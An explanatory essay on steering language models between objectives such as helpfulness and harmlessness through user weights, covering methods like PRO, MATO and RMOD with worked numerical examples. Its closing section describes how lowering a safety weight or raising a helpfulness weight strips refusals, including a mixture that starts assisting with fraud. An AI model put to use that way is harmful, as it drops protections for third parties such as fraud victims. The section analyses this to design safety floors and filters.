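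A user's weights can also be estimated from their past choices between pairs of responses. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each choice as σ(w₁ · d₁ + w₂ · d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the differences in the two rewards, and logistic regression can estimate the weights w₁ and w₂. Only pairs in which the objectives conflict are very informative. If one response is 2 higher on helpfulness and 2 lower on harmlessness, a user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 picks it 73% of the time, and a user with weights of 0.65 and 0.35 picks it 65% of the time. Telling these two users apart takes more than 100 such choices. Some methods train a model on earlier interactions to predict the weights, but Son and colleagues warn that such information can be missing or misleading.

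### Why a weight is hard to read

Equal weights don't make a response equally good on every objective. In the earlier example, the three responses had helpfulness rewards of 0, 1 and 2, harmlessness rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the reference model. A second prompt has the same rewards but reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Each cell shows the optimum's average helpfulness, then its average harmlessness, at β = 1.

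| Weight on helpfulness | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.21, 1.79 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50, 1.50 | 1.50, 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.79, 0.21 |

Balancing the two objectives requires a helpfulness weight of 0.95 on the first prompt and 0.05 on the second. The weights only shift the model from its starting behavior, which differs between the two prompts.

How hard they push also depends on the prompt. By the same reasoning as for λ, moving weight from reward r₂ to reward r₁ changes the average of r₁ at the rate

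d/dw E[r₁] = Cov(r₁, r₁ − r₂) / β

If all the likely responses are equally helpful, as with a question about the capital of France, the covariance is zero and moving the helpfulness slider doesn't change average helpfulness. The rate can also be negative, so that putting more weight on helpfulness lowers it. Suppose a second reward is twice the helpfulness reward, so the three responses earn 0, 2 and 4. With all the weight on the second reward, average helpfulness on the first prompt is 1.59. With all the weight on helpfulness, it falls to 1.06, because the switch halves the reward differences between responses. This can't happen while the two rewards have equal standard deviations over the model's responses, which is another reason to normalize them.

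Normalizing the scores doesn't guarantee that a weight has a visible effect. In the Swiss-Knife experiment, Karmakar and colleagues calculated that equal weights on the raw scores would have given harmlessness 52% of the influence, helpfulness 39% and honesty 9%. Normalization evened out these shares, but the correlation between an objective's weight and its score was only 0.21. That isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, although a test with seven weight settings could easily miss a real effect.

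### Compromises that no weight can select

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem, and there are three possible responses.

| Response | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 2 | 0 |
| Flattering | 0 | 2 |
| Tactful | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The tactful response is a best trade-off, since switching to either of the others makes one objective worse. But software that picks the response with the highest weighted sum never picks the tactful one. With a weight of w on honesty, the sums are 2w, 2(1 − w) and 0.8, and the larger of the first two is always at least 1. On a graph of the two rewards, the tactful response lies below the straight line between the other two, and weighted sums can select only responses on the outer edge, the convex hull. Karmakar and colleagues prove that for each candidate on that edge, some set of weights selects it, with or without normalization.

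Sampling from a distribution removes this gap, at least on average. Being blunt half the time and flattering the other half gives an average of 1 on both objectives, which beats the tactful response's 0.8. More generally, average rewards are linear in the probabilities and the KL divergence is convex, two facts that Son and colleagues also use. Blending two distributions therefore gives the same blend of their average rewards, with a divergence no higher than the blend of their divergences. This means that every best combination of average rewards and divergence maximizes some weighted sum. Except in limiting cases with no penalty, the exact mixture can reach all of these combinations by varying w and β.

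However, a user reads one response, not an average. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probabilities and the objectives have equal weights, the optimum gives the tactful response a probability of 0.29 at β = 1 and 0.06 at β = 0.1. With the weaker penalty of β = 0.1, someone who asks for balance gets a blunt or flattering response 94% of the time. A rule based on balance within each response, such as picking the response with the highest minimum reward, would select the tactful one.

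### Setting weights from the prompt

*Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that users struggle to choose weights, for example when honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in a question about a sensitive political topic. Its method, PRO, is a small network that takes the prompt as input and outputs a weight for each objective.

The network learns from existing human choices. For each prompt, several reward models score the response that people preferred, and the target weights are

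w = softmax(r / τ)

where r is the list of scores and τ controls how uneven the weights are. The idea is that people preferred this response because it struck the right balance for that prompt, so its scores should show what mattered.

But a high score can also mean that an objective was easy to meet. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers to a mathematics problem both score 3 for harmlessness, but the preferred answer scores 1 for correctness and the rejected answer scores −1. At τ = 1, the formula gives harmlessness a weight of 0.88 and correctness 0.12, although only correctness distinguished the two answers. Adding a constant to one reward also changes the weights. Basing the weights on the difference between the two answers' scores would avoid both problems, and the dataset contains both answers.

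Liu, Xu and colleagues used PRO's weights to train one model on a reward weighted differently for each prompt, and another to follow weights written in its prompt, which a user can override. The table shows results for the first method, with Qwen2.5-7B as the model and GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 39.79 | 55.3 | 7.81 |
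| Four objectives, equal weights | 44.83 | 44.2 | 7.20 |
| Four objectives, weights from PRO | 50.35 | 63.5 | 7.93 |

PRO did best on all three benchmarks. Equal weights did worse than a single reward on two of them, so they may have been a weak baseline. Shuffling PRO's weights among the prompts would have shown whether its gains came from matching the weights to each prompt.

The other model was compared with Rewards-in-Context on assistant dialogues. With equal weights on three objectives, harmlessness rose from 0.03 to 0.47 and humor from 0.65 to 1.03, while helpfulness slipped from 1.31 to 1.28. Since these tests used fixed weights, the gains come from better training, not from a better choice of weights for the user. A theorem is also meant to show that PRO's shortfall vanishes as its training data grow, but as printed it bounds the shortfall only from below, which can't show that the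 shortfall becomes small.

PRO gives the same weights to everyone who sends the same prompt, so it can supply a sensible default but not separate settings for each user.

### Objectives in the user's own words

Sliders only cover objectives that the developer thought of. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, let users write objectives in plain language, such as "explain concepts for a beginner", and give each one a starting weight. The method needs no tuned models or reward models, because it runs a single model with different prompts. At each token, it works as follows:

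1. Run the model without any objectives, once with each objective alone, and once with all the objectives and their weights in the prompt.
2. Score the text so far on each objective k. The score R_k is the log-probability of the text with the objective in the prompt, minus its log-probability without it.
3. Set each weight in proportion to the user's starting weight times exp(−R_k/τ), so that objectives with low scores count for more.
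4. Multiply the single-objective predictions, raised to these weights, by the prediction from the prompt with all the objectives.
5. Strengthen the result's difference from the plain model in a series of small updates (80 in the experiments), then draw a token.

Step 3 can override the user's weights. Suppose a user gives expertise a weight of 0.8 and accessibility 0.2, and the scores so far are 1.5 and 0.5. At τ = 1, the new weights are 0.60 and 0.40, so a ratio of 4 to 1 has become about 1.5 to 1. Widening the gap between the scores by another 1.4 would shift the weights as much as starting from equal weights would. Because the scores are sums over all the tokens, gaps of this size can easily build up in a long response. The user's weights also appear in the prompt, so they still have some influence. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the sums grow with length and preserve early imbalances.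 In a small test, a moving average worked slightly better than a sum.

The main test used 945 questions, each with four preferences, and GPT-4o graded each response from 1 to 5 on each preference. Qwen3-8B averaged 3.66 without seeing the preferences, 4.19 with them in its prompt, and 4.30 with MATO. Putting the preferences in the prompt therefore gave more than four fifths of MATO's improvement. The next table shows results for different numbers of preferences. MATO's times are for branches running in parallel.

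| Preferences | Score, prompt only | Score, MATO | Seconds per token, prompt only | Seconds per token, MATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.31 | 4.33 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4.15 | 4.30 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 3.51 | 3.88 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 3.10 | 3.36 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 3.15 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

With two preferences, MATO takes twice as long for almost no gain, and Luo and colleagues themselves suggest that a plain prompt may be preferable for two to four preferences when speed matters. Adjusting the weights contributes little on its own. Turning this adjustment off for Qwen3-0.6B lowered the score on the worst-served preference from 1.87 to 1.80.

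A plain prompt is worse at following numerical weights. When Luo and colleagues varied the balance between helpfulness and humor, prompting produced unevenly spread compromises between the two. MATO's compromises were more evenly spread. Models tuned for the two objectives moved smoothly from one to the other but generally scored lower.

### When nobody gives any weights

Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), from Son and colleagues, needs no weights from anyone. It looks for the distribution that does best under the least favorable weights:

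max over π of min over w of Σ w_j · E[r_j] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The inner minimum puts all the weight on the objective with the lowest average reward, so a distribution can do well only by raising that reward. Swapping the order of the maximum and minimum doesn't change the result. For fixed weights, the best distribution is then the usual closed form, and its value is β · log Z, as in the earlier proof. The remaining step is to find the weights that minimize β · log Z.

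The slope of β · log Z with respect to w_j is the average of r_j. Moving weight from an objective with a higher average to one with a lower average therefore reduces β · log Z, until the averages are equal or one objective has all the weight. In the two-prompt example, the method would give helpfulness a weight of 0.95 on the first prompt and 0.05 on the second, with no added information about either prompt.

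Son and colleagues state that a weaker penalty concentrates the weights on one objective and a stronger one spreads them out. The formula gives the opposite in this example, where helpfulness gets all the weight on the first prompt at β = 2 but only 0.54 at β = 0.1. Their experiments did show the pattern they describe, perhaps because the search starts from equal weights and takes smaller steps when the penalty is strong.

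In practice, the reference model writes 16 candidate continuations of 16 tokens each, and trained value functions predict each candidate's final reward for every objective. The software then searches for the weights and appends the candidate with the highest weighted sum. This last step has the same problem as the poem example, where no weights can select the tactful response. The procedure can therefore be fair on average while each response favors one objective.

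The test on helpfulness and harmlessness, which are typical user demands, used Gemma-2-2B. Each response received a score for both, and a method won a comparison if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower of the reference model's two. With GPT-4o as the judge, RMOD won 59.1% of the time and the same procedure with equal weights won 57.6%. With 1,024 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The lead was larger, up to 20%, when the judges were the reward models whose scores the value functions were trained to predict. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 0.32 for a single model. A model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses was as fast as a single model and won 57.9% of the time.

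Finding the worst-served objective also requires comparing one reward with another. Even adding a constant to one reward can change which objective counts as the worst served. Luo and colleagues note the same difficulty for MATO.

### Simulated users and real ones

All of these results come from reward models or language models acting as judges. Luo and colleagues state that their work involved no human subjects. The "user" in these tests is a set of weights or, in MATO's main test, four preferences drawn at random. The tests therefore don't show what happens when people ask for the wrong thing or change their minds after seeing the result.

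Disagreement between people is indirect evidence that personal settings could help. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, people comparing summaries agreed with one another only about two thirds of the time, so no single model could have pleased all of them. But some of that disagreement was probably carelessness, which no setting can fix. Asking the same person to judge the same pair twice would help to separate carelessness from real differences in preference.

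A direct test would let people choose their settings, then show them unlabeled responses generated at their own setting, the default, and another participant's setting. If people prefer their own setting to the default but like another participant's just as much, the default was badly chosen and personalization added nothing. Some participants should get a slider that has no effect on the responses, because people may like a response more when they believe they controlled it.

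### Who should set the limits?

Users who can lower λ to 0 can also turn off refusals. In the earlier fraud example from Liu and colleagues, the mixture began to help with the fraud even at λ = 1/6. Negative weights on harmlessness go further by favoring harmful responses.

One argument for user control is that people want different things, and a developer who picks one compromise imposes it on everyone. A novelist and a schoolteacher may reasonably want different levels of caution. Refusals also have drawbacks, and Son and colleagues warn against models so cautious that they provide no information. For open-weight models, limits on these settings are also hard to enforce. Anyone who has downloaded both models can already run the reference model alone, so allowing λ = 0 gives them nothing new.

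One argument for a floor is that lowering the setting often harms someone other than the user, such as a victim of fraud. Son and colleagues argue that critical objectives such as safety should never fall below a certain level. Users may also remove more protection than they intended, since a weight is hard to interpret and λ changes everything at once. A company that hosts the model can enforce a floor because it runs the software.

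A minimum λ preserves refusals much better on some prompts than on others. Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses, and the reference model refuses a harmful request 1% of the time and the aligned model 99%. At λ = 0.5, the mixture refuses only 50% of the time, and keeping refusals at 95% requires λ of at least 0.82. If the aligned model refused 99.99% of the time instead, the mixture would refuse 91% of the time at λ = 0.5.

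Fixing the safety setting and letting users adjust the rest isn't enough either. In the wasps' nest example, the developer would do this by fixing the harmless model's λ at 1 and letting users choose the helpful model's λ.

| λ helpful | spray | wait | call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

At λ = 3, helpfulness outweighs the protection even though the safety setting is unchanged, so the developer would have to cap the other settings as well.

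Karmakar and colleagues suggest limiting the text itself by discarding candidates above a harmfulness threshold before the software chooses among the rest. Users could then set any weights they liked for tone, length or bluntness, because the threshold wouldn't depend on those weights. The filter would be only as good as the model that scores harmfulness, and it would need a fallback for when every candidate fails. For a hosted service, it still seems a better safeguard than a minimum λ, since it restricts harmful responses without limiting other uses of the slider.
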